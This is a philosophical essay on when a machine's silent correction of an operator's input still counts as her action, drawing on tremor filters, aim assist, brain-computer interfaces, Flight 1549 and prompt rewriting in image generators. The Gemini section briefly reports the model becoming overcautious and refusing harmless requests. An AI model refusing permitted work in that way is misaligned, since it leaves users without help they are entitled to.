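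It is hard to deny that people originate their own actions, but less clear what originating an action involves. Pears thought that if an experimenter stimulated the part of someone's cortex where a movement begins, the subject would still originate an intentional action, although in another sense the experimenter would originate it. He admitted that this greatly strains the concept. The argument is persuasive mainly because of the claim in step 4 that the outcome is up to someone else. John Bishop gave the strongest version of that claim. Buckareff (2025) quotes him in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* as saying that how the body moves is "wholly up to the neurophysiologist", even if the neurophysiologist adopts a general policy of matching the patient's intentions. The neurophysiologist could still drop that policy.

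The ruler-catching device that Kasahara and colleagues modified is a real example of roughly this situation, because the person already intends to close her hand when the device closes it for her.

### Holding the wires

Bishop agreed with Peacocke about the neurophysiologist but thought the ban excluded too much. He imagined a patient whose prosthetic aid has parts outside the skull. A wire breaks, and an assistant holds the two ends together until someone can solder them. Every movement the patient makes in the meantime depends on the assistant intentionally holding the wire. It would be odd to say that the patient has stopped acting, since the assistant is doing the same job as solder.

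Both helpers are links in the causal chain, so Bishop needed a principle to distinguish them. In *Natural Agency* (1989), he argued that the neurophysiologist pre-empts the patient's control, whereas the assistant pre-empts no one's. Once the patient has formed the intention, starting the movement is entirely up to the neurophysiologist, and the patient exercises no further control.

To say what control consists of, Bishop turned to feedback. Most movements last long enough for the brain to adjust them on the way, using signals from the muscles and the eyes. If the neurophysiologist watches the patient's arm and steers it towards what the patient intended, there is a control loop that keeps the movement on course, but the loop closes in the neurophysiologist's brain. According to Aguilar's manuscript *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, Bishop presented the resulting account as the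 "Final Breakthrough". On this account a person performs a basic intentional action (one she doesn't do by doing something else) if and only if:

- she has an intention to do it;
- that intention causes behaviour that amounts to doing it;
- the causal mechanism satisfies the sensitivity condition;
- if the mechanism involves feedback, the signal goes back to her central mental processes "if to anyone's".

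The last three words of Bishop's clause matter a great deal when the helper is a machine. A motor controller has no mental processes, so feedback that goes only to the controller reaches nobody's mental processes. Read literally, the clause would therefore be satisfied if a machine steered a patient's arm from start to finish and gave her no feedback, but not if a human did the same. Bishop wrote it with people in mind, and extending it to machines would first require deciding when a machine counts as a second agent.

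Aguilar raises two objections that don't depend on machines. In the first, the neurophysiologist passes the feedback to the patient. If the assistant can carry signals from the patient's brain to her arm, the neurophysiologist can carry them from her arm to her brain. Both brains then receive the feedback, so its destination can no longer explain why the neurophysiologist undermines the patient's action and the assistant doesn't. Bishop thinks of agents as functional systems that extend their reach through mechanisms. Aguilar argues that, on this view, the patient and the neurophysiologist look like two parts of one larger system.

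In the second objection, mirrors and fake images give the patient visual information that she uses to try to control her movement. The information reaches the right person's brain, but the movement matches her intention only by accident. In a 1963 experiment by Nielsen, which Aguilar mentions, people watched someone else's hand moving exactly in step with their own and believed it was theirs. Bishop could require that the feedback originate in the movement itself. He would then have to say when information counts as coming from its source, and theories of knowledge have deviant cases of their own.

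These objections rely on cases that are less unusual with machines than in neurophysiology. A surgeon at a robot's console sees the instrument only through the system's display and feels it, if at all, through motors in the handles, so all her feedback comes through the same machine that changes her input. If the relay objection succeeds, her ability to watch the instrument and adjust does not by itself show that the movement is hers.

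Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, adds a simpler counterexample. Some actions, such as a blink, are over too quickly for feedback to guide them. If an intervener detects someone's intention to blink and triggers the blink himself, no feedback goes to the wrong person, so Bishop's clause does not rule the case out. A single shot in a game is similar, because the player cannot steer the bullet after firing.

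Magill thinks Peacocke's ban is right and that the assistant doesn't break it. The patient's movement depends on the assistant's intention to hold the wires, but the causal route runs through the wires. In the neurophysiologist's case, the route runs through his intentions, because he learns what the patient wants and then decides to bring it about. Magill also considers an intervener who has only a switch, which can block the patient's movements but cannot produce any. Any movement he allows is still the patient's action, just as a person in restraints performs the movements that the restraints allow.

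This account is better than the feedback clause because it explains both helpers and also covers fast movements. It also fits the difference between a machine that limits the operator's input and one that blends with or replaces it. A virtual fixture that cancels any command to enter a forbidden region is a switch of Magill's kind, so the surgeon's movements inside the permitted region remain hers. A machine that adds its own command is more than a switch, and whether it violates the ban depends on whether the route includes anyone's intentions.

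### Whether a machine can be the second agent

Excel and lane-keeping systems have no intentions, so if the ban covers only another person's intentions, it doesn't apply to any machine. Buckareff argues that this exemption is too easy. He writes mainly about free will, and in particular about Derk Pereboom's example in which neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason more selfishly, so that he is certain to decide to commit murder. Pereboom thinks Plum is acting, though not freely. Buckareff replies that Plum isn't even acting intentionally, because the neuroscientists are guiding his decision. On his account, an exercise of agency has to begin with an intention the agent forms in response to reasons, and her own capacities have to guide the process until she has carried the intention out. Another agent's powers can break that guidance, particularly if she isn't knowingly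 cooperating with that agent.

Buckareff then considers a case in which no other agent intervenes directly. A surgeon has implanted a fail-safe device programmed to execute a person's intentions when they align with its designer's. The device is not an agent, but it does what a human intervening on the same terms would have done, and that human would undermine the person's agency. Buckareff concludes that the device undermines her agency too, because it implements its designer's intentions by proxy. The two sets of intentions needn't be the same. In another of his examples, Maria intends to give to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist intervenes to ensure that she gives to some famine relief organisation or other. Buckareff still counts the process as deviant, although Maria's gift goes where she wanted.

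If he is right, a maker needs to do more than point out that its machine has no mind to show that the operator performed the action. The maker itself has purposes, whether it is a game studio that bends bullets towards enemies or a manufacturer whose cars resist crossing a solid line.

One could object that such a device has no discretion. The neurophysiologist was a threat because he could have refused or done something else at the time. A controller that turns each input into a fixed output can do neither. Its designer made all the choices before the operator touched the controls, and the device now transmits signals much as a nerve does. It would be strange if a nerve graft stopped being the patient's because a surgeon had planned where it should go.

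Buckareff accepts much of this. He imagines Plum with a reliable prosthetic that replaces damaged pathways in his brain and lets him make decisions again. Plum's agency survives because the prosthetic has no intentions, does a job that living tissue would otherwise do, and is part of the system that is Plum. Buckareff thinks Plum's agency would also survive if neuroscientists pledged always to help him achieve his goals, whatever they themselves wanted, although they would then share responsibility for the murder.

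But somebody designed the prosthetic as well, and presumably meant it to do what it does, so the difference between it and the fail-safe has to be in what their designers intended. The prosthetic's designer wants the user to carry out whatever she intends, while the fail-safe's designer wants her to carry out only what he approves of. A real device can therefore be classified by what it does when the operator intends something its designer wouldn't want. A tremor filter passes every slow movement, including a disastrous one, so it belongs with the prosthetic. An emergency lane-keeping system belongs with the fail-safe, at least at a solid line, where it is built to oppose a crossing unless it recognises that the driver means to cross or she overpowers it.

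Buckareff's verdict seems too strong even for the fail-safe if the device only blocks movements. A driver whose car prevents her from crossing into the oncoming lane is surely still driving in her own lane. Magill's restraints explain why, and it is hard to see what the designer's motives could add. Buckareff is more convincing about a device that takes over executing the action, as his wording suggests the fail-safe does.

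Some of the machines in the last section fit neither description. When the simulated pilot in Yoneda and colleagues' block-pushing task did nothing, the assistance pushed the block into one zone or the other anyway. Nobody, including the designers, intended that particular result, so the machine was not a proxy for anyone. It was also unlike a nerve, which doesn't move an arm without a signal.

### Three interfaces with the same success rate

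Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, discusses machines that raise the more serious doubt. If a user has to perform a mental exercise to issue each command, that exercise is her action and the interface only produces its effects. But some users say that control becomes automatic. One paralysed patient with 96 electrodes in her motor cortex reported moving a robot arm without intermediate mental commands, and the first user of a Neuralink implant said he just thought about where he wanted the cursor to go. Yashin notes that this evidence comes from the users' own reports. If these reports are accurate, moving the cursor is a basic action for these people, as raising an arm is for others, and a fault in the machine can mean that they didn't act at all.

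In his examples, the user looks at an image on a screen and uses brain activity either to select it, so that she can drag it to a folder, or to delete it. In each example, she intends to select the image and the interface selects it.

In the first case, the interface is good but imperfect and is about to miss her intention. She happens to blink, the blink corrupts the recording, and the interface registers the right command only because of this. Yashin says that she did not select the image. Her intention was necessary, since nothing would have happened without it, but the interface doesn't work by blinks and she had no control over this one.

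In the second case, there is no blink. A classification error in the computer would have lost the command, but a second computing error happens to cancel the first. Yashin treats this case as deviant too, although both errors occur outside the operator's body.

In the third case, the interface is almost perfect, but its designer has added a module that randomly switches commands, so that "select" sometimes becomes "delete". This time the module starts to switch the user's command but malfunctions, and the image is selected. Yashin says that the user selected it. Her command went through an interface that was working properly, and only the module meant to interfere with it failed.

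The three interfaces succeed about equally often, and the user cannot tell from her own experience which one she has. In the second and third cases, she gets what she intended because of a malfunction in the electronics. Yashin argues that the verdicts differ because the lucky error in the second case occurs inside the system through which the user acts, while the module in the third case is outside it. Whether someone has acted through a machine therefore depends on where the boundary of the acting system lies. For bodily actions, the boundary is the body, so the question rarely arises.

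Yashin doesn't offer a general rule for drawing the boundary, and his cases show why one would be hard to find. Suppose the manufacturer builds the randomising module into the main circuit board and sells them as one product. The signals follow the same path as before, but the module now looks like part of the interface, and the verdict on the third case is in doubt. Yashin treats the module as outside the interface because someone introduced it as a fault and the user would have a better interface without it. This reasoning depends on what the parts are for, so the designer's purposes, which Buckareff worried about, matter again in drawing the boundary.

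The cases also count against the earlier conditions of fine sensitivity and sustained guidance. An interface with two commands cannot be sensitive to small differences between intentions, because many slightly different intentions produce the same selection. Once it has classified the user's brain activity, she also has nothing to guide continuously. A theory that requires either condition implies that a paralysed person who runs her life through such an interface never acts by means of it. Yashin prefers theories based on which pathways, in the combined system of person and machine, reliably connect intentions with outcomes.

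On this approach, silently corrected actions readily count as the user's. The second case is deviant because two errors cancelled by luck, whereas an error-correcting component regularly cancels errors because somebody built it to. If the component lies inside the boundary, the system is working normally when it cancels an error, and the resulting action is the user's.

### Counting the tool as part of the agent

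Defenders of extended agency go further and count the machine as part of the agent. If a tremor filter is part of the surgeon in the way her own nerves are, no second agent comes between her intention and the stitch, so Peacocke's ban does not apply.

The best support for this is how little people know about their own bodies. Pears observes that someone who clenches her fist sends an impulse down a particular nerve without intending that specific impulse. At most she intends to send whatever impulse will close the hand. A skilled typist may be unable to say which finger types the letter S. People ordinarily act without knowing most of what happens between intention and movement, so a movement doesn't stop being the operator's own just because a machine corrected the input silently. But Pears sets two conditions for a person using a device: it must be "in some sense, part of himself", and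 he alone must operate it.

Those conditions exclude more than they seem to. The cut-off on a NeuroArm robot fits them fairly well if the surgeon has set it to her own tremor. A lane-keeping system in a hired car fits them poorly, since the driver may have first used it an hour ago and the manufacturer decided how it behaves. A device that its maker can reprogram remotely is a doubtful case even if the operator has relied on it for years, because the maker can change how it carries out her intentions without involving her.

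It is also not enough that the moving part belongs to the agent. Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, returns to Harry Frankfurt's 1978 question of when a person guides her behaviour and when only some local process in her body does. When the light fades, a process in a person's body widens her pupils very precisely, but she doesn't widen them herself. Aguilar also mentions anarchic hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand carries out complex actions that the patient doesn't own. If a living hand can do that, a prosthetic one can too. A defender of extended agency therefore has to show both that the tool is part of the operator and that she guides what it contributes.

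Some writers claim instead that the operator and the tool together form a new agent. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, examines whether extended human–machine systems can count as autonomous agents, and compares a notion of agency based on intention with one based on how living things maintain themselves and on sensorimotor autonomy. Even if a surgeon and her robot formed one agent, its actions would not necessarily be the surgeon's own, just as a committee's decision is not necessarily each member's own.

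### A silent correction that matches exactly

In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) argues that a theory of action should start from control instead of searching for the right causal history. He thinks the climber's case strikes everyone as a problem because the climber lacks control. He adopts Frankfurt's notion of guidance, which doesn't require the agent to do anything at the time. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the car's movement is still under her guidance if she is prepared to intervene and able to do so more or less effectively.

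The table applies each view to a correction that the operator isn't told about and that produces exactly what she intended.

| View | The executed action is hers if |
|---|---|
| Causal theory with no further clause | Her intention caused it |
| Peacocke | It was sensitive to her intention, and no other person's intentions were in the chain |
| Bishop | The machine did not pre-empt her, and any feedback returned to her |
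| Magill | The route ran through no one else's intentions; dependence on them is harmless |
| Buckareff | The machine serves whatever she intends, and doesn't guide the process towards its designer's ends |
| Yashin | The correction was part of the normal working of the system she acts through |
| Extended agency | The tool is a reliable part of her |
| Di Nucci | She was ready and able to intervene |

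A tremor filter does well on nearly every row, though the result on Di Nucci's is less certain because a surgeon cannot intervene in the removal of a single twitch. She can still stop or redirect the instrument, which is probably enough. The views disagree more about bullet magnetism. Suppose a player aims slightly to the left of an enemy and fires, and the game bends the shot to hit him. Firing was her own action. Two examples from Pears help answer whether she also hit the enemy intentionally.

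In one of Pears's cases, a gunman points his rifle too far to the left, and a crosswind he hasn't noticed carries the bullet into his victim. Pears says that the gunman killed intentionally, but that anyone reporting it should add that he was lucky. In the other case, a field gun's shells always drift to the right, and its sight compensates. The gunner doesn't know about the drift and thinks he is firing straight at the target. Pears says without qualification that the gunner hits it intentionally, because his mistake is purely theoretical as long as he has the sight.

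Like the gunman, the player aimed badly, but like the gunner, she had equipment that reliably makes up for an error. The game corrects her own error, whereas the gunner's sight corrects the gun's. She had help rather than luck, since the studio built the game to do this every time, and having had help is compatible with having hit him intentionally.

Buckareff's view gives the player a weaker claim to the hit. If she had meant to fire a warning shot just past the enemy, the software would still have bent the bullet into him. The hit matched her intention because she happened to want the result the studio had built the game to produce.

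## When correction becomes substitution

Whether the game corrects the player's shot or substitutes another depends on whether she meant to hit the enemy or warn him. An engineer or an accident investigator would prefer a test that doesn't depend on the operator's state of mind. There are six plausible tests for when a change counts as a substitution, and some come closer to meeting that preference than others.

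### Six tests and what breaks them

The machine's share of the executed action is a poor test of substitution. Under this test, a change is a substitution if the arbitration weight α exceeds 0.5, meaning the machine contributed more than half of the action. In Amazon's system for picking items out of a tote, α averaged 0.68 while the arm was helping people fetch the items they wanted. At exactly 0.5, which the test allows, an operator who pushes against a robot's motion can get none of the movement she wanted. The test also can't be applied to a tremor filter, which has no α because it issues no command of its own.

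An alternative test, based on the size of the change, would call it a substitution if the executed action u is further than some threshold d from the raw input uₕ (‖u − uₕ‖ > d), but no value of d classifies every case correctly. Motion scaling at 10-to-1 removes nine-tenths of a surgeon's hand movement and leaves the movement she wanted. An autocorrect program that turns "I will now attend" into "I will not attend" changes only one letter but reverses the meaning. Measuring the distance in meaning would help, but it would require knowing what the writer meant.

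Perhaps a correction becomes a substitution when the operator's input makes no difference, so that any other input she might have given would have led to the same action. The answer then depends on which other inputs count. If only small variations count, every spelling corrector substitutes, since it is meant to turn both "teh" and "hte" into "the", but if every possible input counts, almost no machine does. The test also misses machines that respond to the input in the wrong way, such as a steering system that turns the car left when the driver steers right.

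The goal test classifies the swapped steering correctly. It counts a change as a substitution if the executed action did not serve the result the operator was trying to bring about. But it misses substitutions that do serve the operator's goal. If a chess site silently replaces a player's blunder with a move that wins the game, the change passes the test because she wanted to win. Yet she didn't play that move. The test also counts a correction as a substitution when the result fails through bad luck, as when a tremor filter works perfectly but the stitch tears anyway.

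Under the endorsement test, a change is a substitution if the operator would reject it after hearing exactly what the machine changed and why. But people change their minds. Suppose an employee writes a furious resignation, and her email program silently turns it into a request for a meeting. A week later she is relieved and approves of the change, even though she never asked for a meeting. Conversely, a vain surgeon might reject a tremor filter on learning of it, even though every stitch went where she meant to put it.

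Under the last candidate criterion, a change is a substitution if the operator could not decline it in advance, resist it at the time or undo it afterwards. But a surgeon cannot decline the removal of a single twitch, and removing it does not replace her movement with a different one. Conversely, a geneticist can now switch off Excel's date conversion, but if she does not know about the setting, Excel will still turn her gene name into a date.

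### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese less than two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost nearly all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took the controls and glided down to the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) reconstructs his stick inputs second by second.

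On an A320, computers read the pilot's sidestick and move the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. No cable connects the stick to the elevators. The computers also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Increasing this angle adds lift until the wing stalls and loses much of it. Once the angle passes a threshold, the stick commands the angle of attack directly. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft settles at the threshold. If he pulls fully back, he commands the maximum the software allows, which was 17.5° on this flight.

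The protection also damps the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly trades height for speed. An aircraft held at a constant high angle of attack tends to enter one, so the computers lower the commanded angle when the speed is falling or the nose is rising. Ashling (2011), in the pilots' forum discussion *A320 and the Miracle on the Hudson*, quotes the submission in which Airbus explained the damping to the investigators. In a flare, the pull that softens a landing, the nose rises and the speed falls, so the damping tends to oppose the flare when the protection is active.

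The protection was active because the aircraft was slow. Sullenberger believed he was staying safely above the lowest selectable speed, but in the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below it. The aircraft has a spoken low-speed warning, but ground-proximity alerts take priority over it, and 15 of those sounded during the last 300 feet. Sullenberger had also unknowingly helped keep the protection running by starting the auxiliary power unit soon after the bird strike, long before the checklist called for it. If he hadn't, the computers would have left normal law, the control mode that includes the full set of protections.

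At about 100 feet the pilot began to pull back on the stick. He eased off briefly, pulled again, and at 50 feet pulled harder. Two seconds before touchdown the stick reached its rear stop, at 16° of travel, and he held it there. The aircraft hit the water at 125 knots with an angle of attack between 13° and 14°, about 3.5° less than the maximum he was commanding. It was descending at 12.5 feet per second, whereas its certification had assumed 3.5 feet per second, according to *Airbus SAS A320-214 US Airways Flight 1549, N106US*, an account by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

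Airbus simulated the last 300 feet of Flight 1549's descent and found that the aircraft had performed as designed. The protection was active from 150 feet, and for the last seven seconds the computers had reduced the effect of the captain's pull. The investigators also had pilots ditch in a simulator in Toulouse, aiming for a descent angle of 0.5° at the water. In 11 of the 12 usable runs the angle was between 1.5° and 3.6°, and Flight 1549's had been 3.4°. In the other run, an Airbus test pilot came in fast, levelled off just above the water and let the aircraft slow down. These pilots knew in advance that the engines would fail, and they were in no danger.

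The NTSB does not report a simulation of the final seconds with the damping removed. Airbus argued that such a simulation would be speculation, because the damping had already affected the flight before the flare. That is a fair point about the whole descent, but without the simulation nobody can say how much softer the landing would have been.

On one reading, the software thwarted the flare. According to the FAA account, which Sullenberger helped to prepare, the protection "inhibited the flare" and the pilots did not know it could have this effect. One of Ashling's opponents on the forum, who posts as CONF iture, points out that the 17.5° limit is already about three degrees short of a stall. He thinks the computers should not have held the aircraft well below a limit that was itself safe. A later thread, *Sully's Flare on the Hudson* (2017), argues that Airbus should have made the damping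 fade out near the ground.

On the other reading, the software saved him from a stall. The NTSB notes that he could pull the stick all the way back without risking a stall, when he had little attention to spare for his airspeed. Ashling argues that the aircraft was about 25 knots below the normal speed for its flap setting and had almost no energy left to slow its descent, and that a stall just above the water would have been catastrophic. Airbus added that without these computers, the crew would have been flying in and out of the stall warning. The writer William Langewiesche also argued for giving the aircraft part of the credit, as AVweb's *Saint Sully* recounts.

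The two readings are compatible because they concern different parts of the software. The stall limit protected him, and the damping term kept him from using some of the angle of attack below that limit. The NTSB blurs this distinction by saying, in one sentence, that the aircraft could not reach its maximum angle of attack and that it provided "maximum performance for the weight and configuration". Since 3.5° went unused, "maximum performance" can only mean the most that the control software allowed at that moment.

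Some of the missing 3.5° of angle of attack would probably have helped him, but the full amount might have broken the fuselage. An aircraft's nose-up pitch is roughly its angle of attack minus the slope of its descent. On the same slope, an angle of attack of 17.5° would have put the nose about 14° up, and higher if the extra lift had flattened the descent. Airbus expected major structural damage above about 15° of pitch.

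The investigators attributed the difficult flare to the low airspeed, and the low airspeed partly to stress and workload. Their recommendation about the protection was that the FAA require airlines flying Airbus aircraft to teach pilots that it can reduce the response to the stick, and they did not ask Airbus to change the software.

### Image generators that rewrite the prompt

An image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many services first pass the prompt through software that rewrites it. In July 2022 OpenAI announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that its generator would now produce a more diverse range of people when a prompt did not specify race or gender. The announcement did not explain how. When users asked for a person holding a sign without specifying its text, some of the signs contained words such as "black" or "female", apparently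 because the service was adding those words to the prompt.

OpenAI was more open about DALL·E 3 in 2023. In the model's system card, a document describing its risks and safeguards, OpenAI explained that ChatGPT rewrote users' text to get better pictures and to enforce the company's rules. The rewriting removed the names of public figures, gave people specific attributes and made branded objects generic. Developers using the model through OpenAI's programming interface could not switch this off, but they received the revised prompt with the picture. OpenAI's documentation suggested asking for less rewriting in the prompt itself.

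In the best-known failure, users who asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of historical figures in February 2024 got Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War, and American founding fathers who were not white. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, then restored the feature for some paying users that August. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong* (2024) that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Many users concluded that Gemini was adding words to their prompts, partly because it produced that explanation when they asked. This is weak evidence, since chatbots' descriptions of their own workings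 are often wrong, and Raghavan mentioned only tuning.

By 2025, OpenAI and Google both told developers in their documentation that their image tools could rewrite prompts. According to OpenAI's guide, the language model would revise the prompt automatically, and the tool returned the revised text. Google's reference for its Imagen models described a rewriting feature that was on by default but could be turned off by developers. Google presented the feature as a way to get pictures that better reflected the intent of the original prompt. The app determines whether the person who typed the prompt sees the revised version.

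Prompt rewriting differs from the other cases because the raw input leaves most of the result open. "A firefighter" does not fix the person's sex, race, age or surroundings, so the generator has to supply them. Without rewriting, these details come from patterns in the training pictures, which the user didn't choose either. Adding "a woman in her fifties" to that prompt fills a gap. But if the user writes "a German soldier in 1943" and the rewrite adds a description that the period rules out, it contradicts what the user wrote, because the date and nationality already limited who could be in the picture.

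### The tests side by side

The table applies all six tests to five cases, and "yes" means the change is a substitution under that test. The surgeon is placing a stitch, and the filter removes her tremor. The player aims slightly to the left of an enemy, and the game bends the shot into him. The driver crosses a solid line to give a cyclist room, and the lane-keeping system treats this as drift. She overpowers it but passes closer than she meant to. The fourth case is Flight 1549. In the fifth, a generator expands the short prompt about the German soldier and gets the history wrong.

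| Test | Tremor filter | Aim assist | Lane-keeping | Flight 1549 | Prompt rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's share exceeds half | No share to measure | Yes, for direction | No | No share to measure | Yes, by word count |
| Large change to the input | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Another input would have made no difference | No | Only for shots near the enemy | No | No | No |
| Goal not served | No | No | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
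| Operator would reject the change | No | Depends on the player | Yes | Stall limit no, damping probably yes | Yes |
| Operator could not decline or undo it | Yes, for a single twitch | Yes, once she fires | No | Yes | No, she can discard the picture |

Under the refusal test, removing a twitch is a substitution but the push back towards the cyclist is not, which is nearly the reverse of the sensible answers. Whether the operator could refuse surely matters when people assign blame, but it doesn't tell us whether the machine did what she was doing. Share and distance are no better as tests, though they are easy to measure and a large value is a reason to look more closely. Both miss the case of the car, where a small change in position could injure someone.

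The goal and endorsement tests give the most sensible answers, but each has a fault. The goal test leaves out how the operator wanted to reach the result, so it accepts the winning chess move. The endorsement test includes this, since most chess players would object to the move, but the operator's later regret or relief can change its verdict on what she was doing at the time. Asking whether she would have endorsed the change when she acted fixes most of this problem. The employee who was resigning would have rejected the altered email then, whatever she thought a week later.

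The test of whether the input mattered is still needed, for cases like that of a child with a toy steering wheel in the back seat. He turns it left just as the car turns left. The car goes where he wants and he is delighted, but he has not steered it. A combined test would therefore count a change as a correction only if both of these hold:

- If the operator had been trying to do something relevantly different, and had acted accordingly, the executed action would have been different too.
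- If she had learned of the change at that moment, with the aims she had then, she would have accepted it as a way of doing what she was doing.

A change that fails either condition is a substitution. The tremor filter passes both easily, while the steering correction and the soldier's picture fail the second. The vain surgeon has to decide whether operating unaided was part of what she was trying to do or only something she would like to boast about. The change to the warning shot fails for any player, but aim assist otherwise passes for a player who just wants to hit things and fails for one who cares about aiming. The studio therefore can't decide this for every player in its code, but it can let each player choose in a menu.

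The combined test has two weaknesses. Its second condition depends on a conversation that never took place, so an investigator can only estimate the answer from what the operator said, what she had learned in training and what she did next. The test also doesn't fully resolve the case of Peacocke's neurophysiologist. His help counts as a correction under the test if the patient would welcome it, but that doesn't establish whether the movement is the patient's own action.

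### A matter of degree

Suppose a game bends a player's shot by one degree to hit the enemy she aimed at, then by five degrees, then by thirty, and finally reverses it after she has fired in the opposite direction. She contributes less to the hit at each step, and there is no particular angle at which the shot stops being hers. The same is true of the robot hand in the cup-and-glass example, which the controller could turn by any amount.

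Substitution is a matter of degree as long as the machine keeps to the operator's target, but it is much closer to all or nothing when the machine picks another one. If a game bends a bullet by two degrees into an enemy the player wasn't shooting at, the small angle doesn't excuse the change. Excel makes the same kind of change when it turns a gene name into a date, since nothing lies halfway between the two.

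A machine can also replace part of an action and leave the rest to the operator. Sullenberger chose to ditch in the Hudson, and he chose the flap setting and the moment to flare. The software reduced how far the nose came up in the last seconds. The landing was still his, but an accurate account would add that the machine substituted its own value for one quantity, the aircraft's pitch.

### When the command and the aim conflict

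In the hardest cases, the operator's command works against her own purpose. John Stuart Mill discussed such a case in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step on to a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could seize him without infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

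The stall limit resembles the bridge case, because a pilot near the ground pulls back to stay in the air, but pulling too far would make the aircraft drop. Unlike the man at the bridge, though, a trained A320 pilot knows about the limit. Airbus built the protection partly so that a pilot could pull fully back and get the best performance available, and Ashling thinks Sullenberger pulled as abruptly as he did because he knew this. When such a pilot pulls fully back, he already means "as much as the wing will safely give", so the computers carry out both his command and his aim.

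The damping term was not part of that understanding, because nobody had taught him about it. This makes the training recommendation more important than it first seems. A pilot who knows that a late pull at low speed will get a reduced response can keep his speed up or begin the flare earlier. If he pulls anyway, he is asking for the reduced response. Training can turn a substitution into a correction without changing the software, because it changes what the pilot means by his input. Training doesn't help if he has forgotten about the damping or has no time to use what he knows.

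In the cyclist case, the machine gets the driver's aim wrong. The driver crosses the line to avoid a collision, but the system acts as if the underlying aim were to stay behind the line. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software meant to keep pilots safe pushed the nose down while they were rightly pulling up.

### "What you really wanted"

Anyone who overrides a person can claim to be serving that person's deeper aim. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were wiser or better with what he actually chooses. Berlin had governments in mind, but the same pattern appears when a machine overrules an input and the result is credited to the operator's true wishes. The combined test is open to the same abuse because it relies on what the operator would have accepted, and a designer can always imagine a more reasonable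 operator than the real one.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism from hard. Soft paternalism interferes with a person's choice only when it isn't really voluntary, for example because she is mistaken about the facts. It also allows interfering for long enough to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism overrides a choice that she makes freely and with full knowledge. Seizing the man at the bridge is soft paternalism, but holding him back is hard if he knows the bridge is rotten and wants to cross anyway. A tremor filter isn't paternalistic, since nobody chooses to tremble. A wheelchair that stops its user from entering a busy road is soft paternalism if she hasn't seen the traffic and hard if she has, but the chair usually can't detect whether she has seen it.

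Appealing to the operator's deeper aim is therefore legitimate only if she already has that aim and would give up the command on learning what the machine knows. An aim she merely ought to have does not qualify. Google's explanation of the Gemini failure shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of aim. Raghavan wrote that people who ask for football players may want to see a range of people, which is probably true of many users. But a company may also want varied pictures, whatever a particular user has in mind, because it doesn't want its product to spread stereotypes. That may be a good reason, but it is the company's, and a change made for that reason against the user's wishes is a substitution even if it is justified. The same is true when a car brakes to protect a pedestrian whom the driver doesn't care about.

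The best practical safeguard is to let the operator insist. If she knows the machine has intervened and keeps pushing, her persistence is strong evidence of what she wants. A driver can overpower an emergency lane-keeping system, and Boeing designed its 777 so that pilots can exceed the software's limits by pulling harder. Sullenberger's stick was already at its stop, so he had no further way to insist. But a frightened pilot also pulls harder, even when he is about to stall, and the force he applies doesn't show whether he knows better than the software or has lost track of his speed.

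## What operators notice and what they feel they did

An operator can resist a correction only if she notices it. People are surprisingly bad at noticing changes to their own movements, and their feeling of having done something depends on more than what they did.

### Drawing a straight line

Nielsen (1963) asked people to draw a line straight ahead of them. Using a mirror, he showed each participant either her own hand or, in the same place, an assistant's hand. While the assistant's hand kept to the line, participants took it for their own and felt that they were moving it. When the assistant drew a curve to the right, participants steered their own hidden hand left to compensate. They still took the visible hand for their own, but it now seemed to move involuntarily. Most of them discovered the trick only after several trials, according to *Altered sense of Agency in children with spastic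 cerebral palsy*.

These participants felt that somebody else's hand was their own. They also felt that they had lost control, although they were steering their own hand quite competently.

In *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) had thirteen people draw on a tablet with a stylus. A mirror hid the hand and showed the line from a computer screen. In some trials the computer tilted the line left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees, so participants had to move their hand the other way to make the visible line go straight, which they did consistently. When the researchers asked which way the hand had gone, participants grossly underestimated how far it had strayed, and nine of the thirteen misjudged its direction. They also did poorly in a second session, when they showed the direction by drawing a line with their eyes closed.

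A recording of the tablet would show a participant steering several degrees to the left, while she would sincerely say she had gone straight. Surgeons at a robot's console are in a similar position, since they watch the instrument on a display and not their hands. If the machine alters the movement, the surgeon's hand may compensate before she notices, and the raw input then already includes her response to the machine. The result also weakens Bishop's condition that feedback must return to the agent, because these participants received feedback and used it well without learning what their hands had done.

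How large a change can go unnoticed depends on the task. *Motor equivalence in motor awareness* (Fasola, Betka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people accepted a visible movement as their own when it deviated by up to 6.5 to 15 degrees. Fasola and colleagues had twenty people move a cursor to a target with a joystick, and tilted the cursor's path by up to 30 degrees. The tilt at which participants were equally likely to accept or reject the movement as their own averaged about 27 degrees. Individual thresholds varied widely, and some must have been extrapolated beyond the largest tilt tested. When the same people controlled the cursor by leaning their whole body, the average was 22 degrees.

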